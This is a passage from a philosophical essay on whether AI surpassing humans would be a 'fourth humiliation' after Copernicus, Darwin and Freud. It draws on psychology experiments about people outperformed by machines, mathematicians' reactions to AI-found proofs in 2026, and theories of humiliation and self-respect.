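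In his 2014 book *The Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi credits Turing with the fourth revolution, because Turing's work showed that humans are not the only ones who can process information logically. Floridi is more interested in how people understand themselves than in whether the change hurts them.

The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk writes about the hurt in an essay on humiliation by machines. Martínez (2010) explains in *La vejación a través de las máquinas* that Sloterdijk finds Freud's sequence faulty because the idea of a machine lies behind all of it. Copernicus made the Earth a part in a system that it does not control. Darwin's theory presented the human body as a machine developed from earlier animal models, and psychoanalysis found a mechanism at work in the mind. Sylla, in *Traumatology and Technology*, cites three of the blows Sloterdijk adds to the list: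 a computer that embarrasses people by its higher intellect, the discovery that humans are incapable in the face of environmental damage, and a blow from robotics, genetics and bionics. Because the list is so easy to extend, it looks more like a way of describing history than a historical law.

The phrase returned in 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Could Deliver Humanity's Fourth 'Great Humiliation'*, reports a speech by Swami Sarvapriyananda, the resident minister of the Vedanta Society of New York, at a summit organised by the broadcaster NDTV in October. After going through Freud's list, he asked whether the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT were delivering the next humiliation. A month later, a post by Behrens Science Museum said that they were, and that perhaps no humiliation would be harder to accept. After pointing out that Freud explained away his critics, the post suggests that people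 who flatly deny that AI understands anything are often afraid of losing their intellectual superiority, though it allows that these people may be right.

### The argument from past blows

The series suggests a comforting argument that humanity has survived every earlier humbling and ended up wiser, so it will also survive being surpassed by AI and learn from it. *The Final Narcissistic Injury*, for example, calls the Copernican blow a painful fall that cleared the way for general relativity, quantum theory and space travel. Weber (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kränkung*, places AI in a long line of technologies that have shaken people's self-image. (*Kränkung*, the German word used in this debate, means something between an insult and an injury.) Weber admires the astronomer Carl Sagan's chapters on humanity's "great demotions", which correct people's inflated view of themselves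 while still paying homage to them. But Weber expects AI to bring losses as well as gains, and doubts that one can have either alone.

Sloterdijk offers a reason why blows might do people good. A child's body builds resistance through illness, and in Martínez's summary, a child's mind matures by absorbing humiliations in manageable doses. On this view, humanity has also absorbed its blows and drawn strength from knowing its weaknesses. But having had measles protects a child only against measles, so past blows are a good guide to the next one only if it is of the same sort.

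The way people recovered from the earlier blows is a reason to doubt this. In the version Kanchwala reports, Swami Sarvapriyananda imagines people telling themselves after Darwin that they might be animals but were "at least" rational animals. They based their pride on a trait that the latest blow had not affected. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin said that humans could be excused for some pride at having risen to the summit of the organic scale. Freud also treats human dominance over the animals as real, and only the gulf between humans and animals as imaginary. His three blows left humans as clever as before relative to everything else on Earth, but a superintelligence would take away the advantage in intelligence that people had relied on to recover their pride.

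People might find something else that makes humans special. The swami recommends looking to ancient traditions for it, and the title of the session, "Can Code Be Conscious?", suggests consciousness as one candidate. A machine could reason far better than people and have no experiences at all. But people's recovery from the earlier blows is no evidence that they could recover this way, because back then they could still believe that reason made them special.

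The earlier blows also came with a compensation, because human beings had made the discoveries themselves. Finding out that the Earth was an ordinary planet also showed how much its inhabitants could work out. Sloterdijk sees a similar compensation in the "unsurpassable satisfaction" of being able to build machines. Martínez quotes him but adds that only a small group has this ability, while everyone else merely uses the results. This resembles Anders's complaint that most people had no part in making the products that make them feel ashamed. With a superintelligence, even the builders' satisfaction might not last, because the machine would soon be better than they were at building its successors.

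### Whether the earlier blows hurt

The comforting argument also assumes that the earlier blows hurt people. Freud presents almost no evidence that they did. He asserts that people took the Earth's central position as a mark of dominance, but he names nobody who grieved its loss.

Several historians think Freud was wrong to say that Copernicus demoted the Earth by moving it from the centre of the universe. Arthur Lovejoy argued in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) that the centre of the medieval universe was its lowest place, furthest from God's heaven, where heavy and corruptible matter collected. Dante put Hell inside the Earth and Satan at its centre. On this view, Copernicus promoted the Earth by placing it among the heavenly bodies, and Galileo wrote in 1610 that the Earth was not the sump where the world's filth gathers. Dennis Danielson, a historian of literature and astronomy, has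 called the story of the Copernican demotion a cliché that later writers made up. One early source is Bernard de Fontenelle, who in 1686 was delighted that Copernicus had humbled people's vanity and congratulated him on it.

The opponents of Copernicus don't fit Freud's account very well either. Turing recalls that in Galileo's time people quoted Bible verses against the new astronomy, such as the one in which the sun stands still for Joshua. They were defending the truth of scripture, and someone could care about that without caring where humans lived. Wounded pride may have been an underlying motive, but that kind of explanation, which Freud also used on his own critics, needs separate evidence.

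Freud's claim of a blow to human self-love has better support in Darwin's case. Reviewing *On the Origin of Species* in 1860, Bishop Samuel Wilberforce, an opponent of the theory, complained of the "degrading notion" that humans had a brute origin, and contrasted it with their supremacy over the Earth and their gift of reason. According to Behrens Science Museum, the idea of the unconscious has humiliated people less, largely because so few understand it.

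So Freud's series may contain only one blow that clearly hurt many people in the way he described. This weakens the comforting argument, because surviving a blow that didn't hurt doesn't show resilience. It also weakens the series as evidence that humanity takes demotion badly. Perhaps most people rarely think about their species' rank.

### A discovery and a deed

The Earth was moving around the sun when Aristarchus said so, and throughout the many centuries when hardly anyone believed him. Humans were related to apes before Darwin, and if there are unconscious thoughts, people had them before Freud. Each of these blows, as far as it was one, was the discovery of something that had always been true. People were therefore bound to be wiser afterwards, at least on that point, because they had exchanged a false belief for a true one.

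Building a superintelligence would differ from Freud's three blows because it would change the world rather than correct an error. The belief that humans are the most capable minds on Earth has been true for as long as people have held it, or at least nobody has shown otherwise. A superintelligence would make it false. People might become wiser through what the machine taught them, but being surpassed would not in itself guarantee that.

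People can also choose not to build a superintelligence. If everyone refrained, people would keep their position without having to deceive themselves, though they would give up whatever the machine could have done for them, which might be a great deal. By contrast, if the authorities had silenced every follower of Copernicus, people would have kept their pride only by remaining wrong about the sky.

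One could correctly object that AI also brings a discovery. If a machine can reason, then reasoning was never exclusive to humans, even before anyone built a computer. The proposed fourth blow therefore has two parts. The first is this discovery, and it belongs with Freud's examples, as do Mazlish's thesis that humans and machines are continuous and much of what worries Swami Sarvapriyananda. Building no more AI would not undo this part, since people already know what present machines can do. The second part is the loss of humans' status as the most capable minds. It is a fact about the universe that superior minds are possible, but one will exist on Earth only if somebody makes it or it arrives some other way.

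The word "could" also obscures the fact that no single person or company can stop everyone else from building the technology. This is probably better evidence of how hard it is for rivals to agree than of servitude, although Butler would have seen it as further proof of servitude. Many people acting together may still be able to prevent the technology from being built, whereas they cannot change the Earth's orbit.

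The distinction supports only limited conclusions. Eradicating smallpox was a deed that changed the facts, and nobody wishes it had been left undone. As a further test, suppose that Turing's pigs evolved, without anyone's help, into gentle creatures with far better minds than humans have. People would have neither discovered an old truth nor done anything they could have refrained from doing. If they would still have good reason to feel humiliated, the reason must be the loss of the position itself. Otherwise, whatever is humiliating about a superintelligence must have to do with humans having made it.

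## Evidence on how people react to machines that outdo them

Anders based his account of Promethean shame on a few anecdotes, and Freud named nobody who had been hurt by Copernicus's theory. Better evidence now comes from psychology experiments in which machines beat people, take their jobs or come to resemble them, and from mathematicians who publicly described, in the autumn of 2026, what it was like when AI overtook them at their life's work.

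### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

*Psychological Reactions to Human Versus Robotic Job Replacement* (2019), by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni, reports eleven studies with more than 2,000 participants. In one of them, 62 per cent of people preferred a human successor to a robot when a colleague had to be replaced, but only 37 per cent did when they imagined losing their own job. If being outdone by a machine were especially humiliating, people would presumably rather lose their own job to another person than to a robot.

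The researchers attribute the reversal to a difference in how much each kind of replacement threatens workers' self-image. Workers replaced by a person can hardly help comparing themselves with someone the employer thinks is better at the job. They learn less about themselves from being replaced by a robot, because nobody expected them to weld all night without a break. Participants did think that robots threatened their economic future more. This is reasonable, since another firm may still hire a welder who was replaced by a better welder, but perhaps not one who was replaced by a machine that every firm can buy.

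These results count against the simple thesis that people feel lowered when a machine surpasses them, and feel worse because the winner is a mere thing. When people considered their own jobs, the studies found that losing to a machine threatened their sense of self less than losing to a human. The results still leave room for a more careful thesis, because a smaller threat is still a threat, and because the participants were thinking about one job in a world where humans still did most things better than robots.

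The preference for human successors when a colleague is leaving may come from a concern for the place of human beings in general, which people set aside only when their own pride is at stake. That would give the dignity claim some support. But people may simply have thought that if one person has to lose a wage, another person might as well earn it.

### What comparison theory predicts

The social psychologist Abraham Tesser developed a theory in the 1980s that fits the job studies well. In his model, the effect of someone else's success on us depends on how well they did, how close they are to us, and how much the skill matters to our view of ourselves. Someone who doesn't play the piano can take pleasure in a sister's success at it, but someone who also hoped to be a pianist is hurt by it, more than by a stranger's success. In a word-guessing experiment that Tesser and Jonathan Smith published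 in 1980, participants who believed that the game measured important abilities gave their friends harder clues than they gave strangers.

According to this theory, being outdone by a machine should usually hurt less than being outdone by an equally skilled friend, because people don't feel close to machines. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a paper on journalism and communication students, adds that comparison depends on how much the other's performance reveals about one's own. For example, a pocket calculator's speed doesn't show whether its owner is good at arithmetic by human standards.

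Several studies support the prediction. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) followed people who exercised alongside human or AI partners. Those with AI partners described comparing themselves with their partner as gentler and less emotionally charged. They found the comparison useful for judging how active they were, but struggled to feel they were really competing. Human partners spurred some people on and discouraged others. *How Does Collective Self-esteem Influence Confrontational Behaviors and Emotional Responses*, a preprint, starts from the observation that people feel less aroused and less threatened when they compete against computer agents. The researchers treated this as a problem and looked for ways to make people more combative, such as raising their self-esteem as members of a group.

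Losing to a computer can even improve performance. Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test* describes an experiment in which some people learned halfway through an intelligence test that a computer was beating them. They didn't get more answers right in the second half, but they found the right answers faster. In earlier research, people losing to other people often began to doubt themselves and did worse.

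AI can also raise people's confidence directly. In experiments on creative work, people who believed an AI had produced a piece felt more confident about their own creativity than people who believed a human had. The effect was weaker for factual work, where people regard AI as their equal or better. So this confidence seems to come partly from looking down on the machine, which nobody could do with a superintelligence.

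However, Futurism's *New Research* reports that people found it demoralizing to lose repeatedly to a robot, and quotes a participant who felt "very stressed". In this experiment, which Alap Kshirsagar and colleagues presented in 2019, a person and a robot arm worked side by side on the same tedious job, counting letters and moving blocks. The person's chance of winning a cash prize depended on who did better. When the robot performed better, people rated it as more competent and less likeable, and rated themselves as less competent.

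Tesser's theory can accommodate this result, since a machine that works at the next table, on the same task, with its score in view, is about as close a rival as a machine can be. Applied this way, the theory risks explaining any result. But it does make a prediction that could prove wrong, that AI will hurt people more as they come to treat it as a colleague and as it reaches the skills they care about most. *Exploring the impact of AI technostress on physicians’ job insecurity and performance*, a survey in three Taiwanese hospitals, fits this prediction. Of the pressures it examined, the sense that AI threatened their self-esteem had the strongest link to doctors' feelings of job insecurity. Doctors who considered the AI more reliable also felt less secure. However, the survey cannot establish which came first. Doctors who already feared for their jobs may have found AI more threatening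 to their self-esteem as a result.

### Changing the definition of what is human

People can also respond to a superior machine by deciding that what it does well was never what mattered. Social identity theory, which attributes much group behaviour to people's wish for their group to be distinct and well regarded, predicts that a group losing on one measure will tend to choose another.

Early research on machines and human identity was mostly about how robots look. In two studies published in 2016, Francesca Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten showed people pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged humanoids, and androids that looked just like people. In both studies, participants expected androids to do the most damage to humans as a group and mechanical robots the least. In the second, they also thought androids blurred the boundary between humans and robots, which accounted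 for the greater damage they expected. A robot could therefore be threatening without being better than people at anything, so this worry is different from the worry about being surpassed.

In *Compensating for the Loss of Human Distinctiveness* (2020), Cha and colleagues found that people compensated for AI's advances by attaching more importance to the traits it still lacked. Santoro and Monin (2023) studied the same response in five experiments with 5,111 participants. They sorted human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using logic and language, and those people think only humans have, such as having a personality or beliefs. Participants who had read an article about AI's progress rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than did those who had read a different article. Benoît Monin told Stanford's business school that AI might be "a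 new reference group", meaning a group against which people define their own.

In three more recent experiments with 920 participants, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found that people who saw robots as having more agency, the capacity to think and act, considered agency less important to being human. They had suspected that a threat to human distinctiveness caused this. *Poets Over Quants* (2025) reports nine studies on careers, with 2,320 participants. People who saw automation as a threat to their job prospects tended to value creativity more, according to Dolan's summary in *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (2025).

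Some of these reactions could reflect good sense rather than wounded pride. Someone who thinks "essentially human" means "found only in humans" should drop logic from the list on learning that a computer can use it, just as someone who thought only humans made tools had to drop toolmaking on learning that chimpanzees make them too. Workers who bet on creativity may only be guessing where the jobs will be. The experiments measure what people rate as important, and wounded pride is only one possible cause of those ratings.

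Mathematicians are now having this argument about themselves. Xena observes that a few years ago many of them would have agreed that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Now that AI proves hard theorems, they spend a lot of time explaining that the prizes were really for understanding, and critics on social media accuse them of moving the goalposts. The blog replies that experts had known for decades that understanding mattered, and that William Thurston, a leading mathematician, argued this in a famous 1994 essay, long before AI gave anyone a motive to say so.

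Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who refuses to use AI, gives an example involving elliptic curves, a type of equation that number theorists study. When two human mathematicians found a record-breaking curve, they also gave a geometric explanation of it. The curves that have since broken the record came only as equations, and Scholze said that mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them. This observation is hard to dismiss as an excuse, because it could be right even if pride motivated it.

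### A scientist who felt inferior

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has given an unusually exact description of Promethean shame, although he doesn't use Anders's term. In that book, published in 1979, he treated the mind as immensely deep and its imitation by machines as very far off. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that the new language models made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior". He felt like "a very imperfect, flawed structure" next to systems with vastly more knowledge and speed. He thought humans might soon be eclipsed, "and rightly so", because they forget things and contradict themselves.

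The phrase "flawed structure" is close to the air force instructor's "faulty construction" in Anders's essay, and "rightly so" suggests that Hofstadter, like T. at the exhibition, had begun to judge people by the machine's standard. But he felt more than shame. He also said that his deepest beliefs were collapsing, because the mind seemed less mysterious than he had thought, and that this depressed him. He would presumably have reacted this way even if the machines had stopped improving well below the human level. The systems of 2023 were far from surpassing people in general, so his fear of humanity being eclipsed was about the future.

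### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

By late 2026 mathematicians were reacting to an actual case. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecasters who, a week earlier, still expected a solution around 2035. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate machine checks of it had finished without errors by the day after the announcement.

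Alpöge reacted mainly with delight, though he might have been expected to suffer more than most. He had cared about the problem since childhood, and as a student had secretly planned to work on it one day. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He calls it natural to feel that this is an end, and in his own case "a loss of a principal guiding light". But he also writes that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled", and he sees the proof as one part of a dawn across science.

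Tesser's theory allows for both hurt and pride in Alpöge's case. He worked closely with Claude on the problem that mattered most to him, so its superiority should have hurt, but he could also take pride in a success he shared. He is a poor guide to how other people feel, because he had that share in the success, works for the company that made Claude, and will have his name attached to the proof. His case does show that an expert can say plainly that a machine outpaced him on such a problem without sounding ashamed.

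Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had no such share in the results, and his blog records his reactions over several months. In September, after AI helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers of theorems. That line, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes, is about rank and comes as close to the dignity claim as anything he wrote. He says in the same post that he never expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, though he might do so for enjoyment. But the worry he feels in the pit of his stomach when he puts his children to bed is about what future they can have.

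In October, an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), his post about it, opens with their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career. Aaronson guesses that she was feeling every possible emotion, but names two consolations: she had always believed the conjecture, while many colleagues doubted it, and everyone in the field was "now in the same boat".

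The second consolation is that if people judge themselves by comparison with one another, as the philosopher Robert Nozick argued, an AI that passes everyone at once leaves each person's place among other people unchanged. Moshkovitz is still an outstanding complexity theorist by human standards. This consoles only someone who compares herself with other humans, whereas the dignity claim is about the position of humanity as a whole. But if most people care mainly about how they compare with other people, humanity's loss of position may trouble them less than philosophers expect. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz complained that the proof was horribly written, imagined a future that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas, and said there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

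In November, an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computers that bears Aaronson's name. His post on the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2026) jokes that since his prediction was right, people should listen to him more in future. Anyone who poses a problem can take some credit for its solution, whoever finds it. On 24 November, after two companies' AIs had settled another central question in his field, he said in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was drinking more than usual, though he "wouldn't call" it sad. The next day, in a post with an excited, unprintable title (2026), he compared the results to Galileo's first look at the stars through a telescope, and his dinner guests waiting for more results to the scene at Mount Sinai. He told readers they were free to hate the companies for "bulldozing our garden" as long as they didn't deny what was happening.

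Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, was calmer. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog Computational Complexity, he predicts that neither a human nor a machine will settle the P versus NP problem in his lifetime. The problem is whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He compares setting today's language models to work on it with sending a crowd of cavemen to the moon. He also says he would be happy to be wrong, and would like it best if such puzzles turned out to be easy, since that might help to cure diseases. Because he wants the answer more than he wants humans to find it, he has little to be ashamed of. But the problem was still open when he wrote, so the post doesn't show how he would react if a machine solved it.

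### Shame, grief, fear and delight

Much of the distress among mathematicians is fear about work, and little of it looks like shame. Quanta Magazine reports that two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono told about 150 students and researchers at Berkeley that their profession "might not even exist" when they graduated, and that they responded with anger and frustration. Xena mentions a young researcher who was considering leaving mathematics because of what it was about to become. A guaranteed income would help with the loss of jobs, but not with the change in mathematics that troubled this researcher.

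*The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026) is an essay by someone who was just starting out as a mathematician. Hampshire expects that nobody will pay people to prove theorems that a machine can prove better, but treats this as secondary to "a profound spiritual crisis", which Hampshire likens to living inside a nightmare. Hampshire doubts that continuing to appreciate and explain proofs found by machines would be enough for people.

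That is closer to grief than to shame, and so are Strogatz's tears for the end of a conversation that began with Archimedes. People grieve when they lose something they love, whereas shame is the feeling that something is wrong with oneself. The two feelings call for different answers, and telling a widow not to compare herself with others would be cruel and beside the point. Strogatz feels pleasure as well as grief, and told Thompson that he is "exhilarated some days" and discombobulated on others.

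Other mathematicians sound more disoriented than sad. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the field's world congress in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett (2026) reports in *The summer AI ate math* that Tao urged his colleagues to ask why they do mathematics. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, calls her article an existential crisis. She notes that machines have been better than people at sums for decades, and asks whether they are now better at pure mathematical reasoning too. People evidently accepted being outdone at sums without much trouble, probably because mathematicians had never thought that sums were what made them mathematicians.

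The shortage of confessions is weak evidence that shame is rare, because people may be less willing to blog about feeling small than about grief or awe, which reflect well on them. But Hofstadter confessed freely, and Aaronson wrote about his fear and awe on a public blog, so embarrassment can't fully explain the shortage. Rubinstein instead posted a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after the announcement. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, and by the next day it had grown to 265 pages.

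### How long a feeling lasts, and what it is evidence of

Almost all the experiments measured reactions within minutes, and many only asked people to imagine situations. In HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work*, for example, 797 participants imagined that they had just finished a poker tournament and had done as well as, or worse than, a human or an AI opponent. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. This is a sensible way to study first reactions, but it cannot show how a poker player would feel after ten years in which no human had beaten the machine.

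Feelings could change in either direction over such a period. Chess remained popular after computers beat its champions, and few children who learn it today seem to mind, which suggests that people get used to being surpassed. But chess players could tell themselves that chess was only a game, and they lived in a world where humans still did the serious thinking. If machines overtook people in one field after another, each loss might be harder to accept than the last. The mathematicians' testimony covers only a few months and comes from people whose work makes them value intellectual ability unusually highly, so it doesn't settle the question.

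Even a lasting feeling would not show that anything bad had happened beyond the feeling itself. The participants in Kshirsagar's experiment rated their own competence lower when the robot did better, although they were as good at counting letters as before. By contrast, people in the job studies felt less threatened by losing their job to a robot than to another person, although they believed, probably correctly, that a robot would do more damage to their prospects. If feelings are so unreliable about something as concrete as employment, we should not expect a survey to show whether humanity has lost its dignity, however miserable or content its respondents are.

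## Humiliation, self-respect and self-esteem

The mathematicians and the people in the experiments felt many different things, but the dignity claim concerns humiliation, which people easily confuse with embarrassment, shame and envy. A man feels embarrassed when he waves back at a stranger, then sees that the stranger was greeting somebody behind him. The feeling passes quickly and doesn't change his opinion of himself. A woman feels shame when she finds a drawer of letters from her sick father that she never answered. She thinks worse of herself, even if nobody else knows. A violinist feels envy when she doesn't get a solo and would rather nobody had it than see her colleague play it. A boy feels humiliated when a teacher reads his failed essay to the class in a silly voice, because the teacher has lowered him in front of others.

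The boy may feel no shame. He may think that the essay was decent and the teacher is a bully. In *The Psychology and Philosophy of Humiliation*, Burton describes humiliation as the public failure of a person's claims to status, and notes that it need not come with shame. On his account, a private failure humiliates people only if they see it through the eyes of others. T., Anders's companion at the exhibition, by contrast, believed he was inferior although nobody had said so. So even if Anders was right about Promethean shame, it doesn't follow that superior machines humiliate anyone.

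### A sound reason to feel injured

Many philosophers who write about humiliation start from Avishai Margalit's 1996 book *The Decent Society*, which calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. Margalit (2020), in *Upokorzenie*, a Polish translation of the book's chapter on humiliation, defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. This definition covers only justified humiliation, which Margalit compares to justified fear. People have a good reason to fear a tiger on the loose but normally have none to fear a fly. Similarly, they can feel humiliated without a good reason, or have a good reason and not feel humiliated.

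Margalit adds that only humans can humiliate, though they can do so unintentionally or through the conditions in which they make others live. His example is Richard III, so deformed that even the dogs growled at him. Margalit holds that Richard had an excellent reason to weep over his fate, but no reason to feel humiliated as long as his deformity was nature's work. When people call old age or ugliness humiliating, Margalit regards this as a metaphor, and suspects that they may be tacitly assuming that God is humiliating them.

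Suppose that Turing's pigs evolve, without anyone's help, into gentle creatures much cleverer than humans. On Margalit's view, people would then be in Richard's position, with something to weep about but no sound reason to feel humiliated. If he is right, losing the status of most capable mind is not humiliating in itself, and anything humiliating about a superintelligence must come from what people did in making it.

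However, Margalit's definition doesn't say which reasons are sound. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes the three kinds of humiliation that Margalit recognises: treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans; taking away their basic control over their lives; and rejecting them from the "Family of Man". Lukes objects that these criteria work well for prison camps and racial insults, where hardly anyone needs persuading, but give little help when people disagree about what an act means. A benevolent superintelligence is such a case. The mere existence of a better mind doesn't obviously fit any of the three kinds, though it might come with a loss of control.

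### How anyone could injure an inherent worth

Margalit himself raises a difficulty he associates with the Stoics. He thinks self-respect is an honour people give themselves simply because they are human. If so, it is hard to see how anyone else could give them a reason to withdraw it. The slave Epictetus could have as much self-respect as the emperor Marcus Aurelius.

The philosopher Daniel Statman used this difficulty to criticize the whole approach in a 2000 paper. He argued that if every human being has a worth that nothing can take away, then neither insults nor torture can reduce it, and a victim who believes in that worth has no reason to think it has shrunk. Statman concluded that humiliation must injure a person's actual sense of their own value, which other people can damage.

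Margalit's first answer borrows from Nietzsche, who suspected that slaves who claim not to care what their masters think actually resent them. Real indifference to others' opinion takes a social confidence that people of low standing rarely have. This plausibly explains why people feel humiliated, but leaves open whether they have good reason to. Margalit's better answer, later in the book, is that being human includes belonging to a human community, so people cast out by others have lost something real, even if their worth is intact.

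One can also answer Statman by distinguishing between denying a person's worth and destroying it. A baker whose rival spreads a rumour about rats has a grievance even if nobody believes it and the bread is as good as ever. Likewise, a guard who treats a prisoner as vermin asserts something false about the prisoner, and the prisoner can rightly resent it.

This answer preserves the idea of justified humiliation in the cases Margalit cared about, but it gives the dignity claim little support. If the claim is about inherent worth, it needs somebody who denies that worth, and a superior mind doesn't do so by proving a theorem. If the claim is about people's actual sense of their own value, as Statman proposed, being surpassed could lower that sense. But that would be felt humiliation, which a change of attitude could remove.

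### Who would be doing the humiliating

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) argues that current chatbots imitate the way people talk but lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. If so, a chatbot presumably can't disrespect anyone either, even when it produces an insult. The paper's concern is the users, who tend to behave towards chatbots as they would towards moral agents, and its subtitle calls chatbot use a violation of self-respect. Anders made a similar complaint about the generals who waited for an electronic brain's ruling.

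A superintelligence might have the capacities that chatbots lack. Margalit would still say it can't humiliate because it isn't human, but he exempts nature because it is neutral, and a mind with opinions about people wouldn't be neutral. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, sees no reason to think that only humans can humiliate. He thinks contempt degrades people even when they never learn of it, as when a neighbour secretly detests someone because of their race. A superintelligence could take excellent care of people's health, safety and comfort while despising them, and on Etinson's account this would humiliate them.

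If a superintelligence held humans in contempt, the humiliation would come from its contempt rather than its superiority. Contempt doesn't require superiority, since bigots often feel it for people more intelligent than they are. A low opinion of someone's work is also different from contempt for the person. Etinson grants that he might reasonably feel humiliated to discover that a respected colleague thinks very little of his work, but he says it would be strange to call this an affront to his human dignity. A superintelligence that correctly judged all human mathematics to be elementary could still believe that every mathematician matters.

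The builders are better candidates under Margalit's definition, because they are human and the new condition would result from what they did. They wouldn't need to intend to humiliate anyone. But Margalit requires an injury as well as a human action, and showing that people acted doesn't show that anyone was injured. A violin teacher whose pupil outplays everyone in the country has also changed every other violinist's rank, but none of them could accuse the teacher of humiliating them.

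What AI builders say and do could affect whether being surpassed is humiliating. In *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), Margalit stresses that the humiliation in inequality and coercion depends partly on what the acts communicate and symbolise. If a company released a batch of proofs with the slogan that human thought was obsolete, mathematicians would have a fair complaint, though the company could have avoided it with a more tactful announcement. Statman puts more weight on intention than Margalit does. In a passage that Etinson quotes, he writes that when nobody means to degrade the victim, "humiliation is often out of place". As far as anyone knows, the people building AI want to cure diseases, get rich or beat their competitors, not to degrade humanity.

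Builders and employers could more easily inflict what Lukes calls "ascriptive humiliation", which is using power to treat people unjustly because of what they are, regardless of what they do. His list of the relevant attributes, taken from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, includes sex, age and intelligence. A hospital that stopped employing human radiologists because they missed more tumours than a machine did would be judging what they do. If it also ignored patients' complaints because it assumed that mere humans couldn't have anything useful to say, it would be humiliating the patients in Lukes's sense. That would be wrong, but the hospital could start listening to patients and still keep the machine.

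There may also be nobody doing the humiliating. Etinson allows that people can lose the marks of social respectability through chance, and he mentions that many regard the memory loss of dementia as a terrible humiliation. On his view, then, being surpassed might humiliate people even if nobody did anything wrong. But such marks distinguish those who have them from those who don't. A person with dementia lives among people who still remember things. If all human beings fell behind the machines together, no one would have lost a mark of respectability that a neighbour still had.

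### Respect for persons and respect for performance

Suppose a brilliant surgeon lets her husband insult her every evening because she thinks she deserves no better at home. She has plenty of self-esteem, in that she judges her abilities favourably, but little self-respect. A terrible singer who knows how bad he is but objects when the choirmaster mocks him has little self-esteem but plenty of self-respect.

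In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect, and the distinction explains how both are possible. Recognition respect means taking proper account of the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. People owe it equally to everyone, including those they dislike. Appraisal respect is a favourable judgement of how good someone is, as a person or in some pursuit, and it properly varies from one person to the next. People can have both kinds of respect for themselves. According to Robin Dillon's *What's a Woman Worth?*, recognition self-respect involves valuing oneself as the moral equal of every other person and being unwilling to accept treatment as something less. In an essay for The Hedgehog Review (2007), Margalit says that people owe social honour to those above them in rank as well as to their equals, but that the respect owed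 to humans as humans holds only between equals.

The existence of a cleverer AI gives nobody a reason to lower their recognition self-respect, because that never depended on being clever. Appraisal self-respect is also fairly secure, since Darwall took it to concern mainly a person's character and conduct. A mathematician who worked honestly for twenty years on a conjecture is no less honest or patient because an AI then settled it in a weekend. Self-esteem, by contrast, can be based on anything, including a person's looks, and AI threatens it when it is based on ability.

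The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Respect* (2020) describes a subjective view, on which people have self-respect as long as they value themselves by their own standards. On this view, someone whose standard was to belong to the cleverest kind of being would lose self-respect when a cleverer machine arrived. On the objective view, certain attitudes and actions show self-respect whatever the person's standards are, and one could tell this person that they had chosen a poor standard.

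John Rawls's account of self-respect supports the sceptics less than Darwall's does. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) treats self-respect as perhaps the most important good that a just society should make available. He defines it as a person's secure conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in their ability to carry it out. He uses "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably, which commentators have criticised, but his definition captures something that Darwall's distinction misses. Someone whose plan of life was to discover new mathematics might still see themselves as everyone's moral equal after the machine's arrival, yet no longer feel that the plan was worth carrying out.

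Society cannot give people self-respect directly, so Rawls is concerned with its social bases, the arrangements that normally allow people to have it. He mentions equal rights and liberties, which publicly confirm that each citizen counts, and associations in which people find that others value what they do. These associations don't have to excel by outside standards. An amateur choir is enough if its activities suit its members' abilities and they appreciate one another. *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (2012), by Cynthia Stark, sets out the common criticism that equal liberty may help citizens recognise their equal status but is unlikely to convince them that their aims are valuable. If so, that conviction has to come mostly from associations such as choirs and mathematics departments.

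A superintelligence need not remove either of these bases. Citizens could keep equal rights, and a choir could go on singing. The mathematician's trouble is real, but how serious it is depends on the plan. A machine that explains prime numbers well might help someone who plans to understand them, but a plan to be the first to prove something about them might be hopeless. Plenty of people have plans, such as bringing up children or keeping a garden, that don't require being better than anyone else.

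### The villager who met Jerry West

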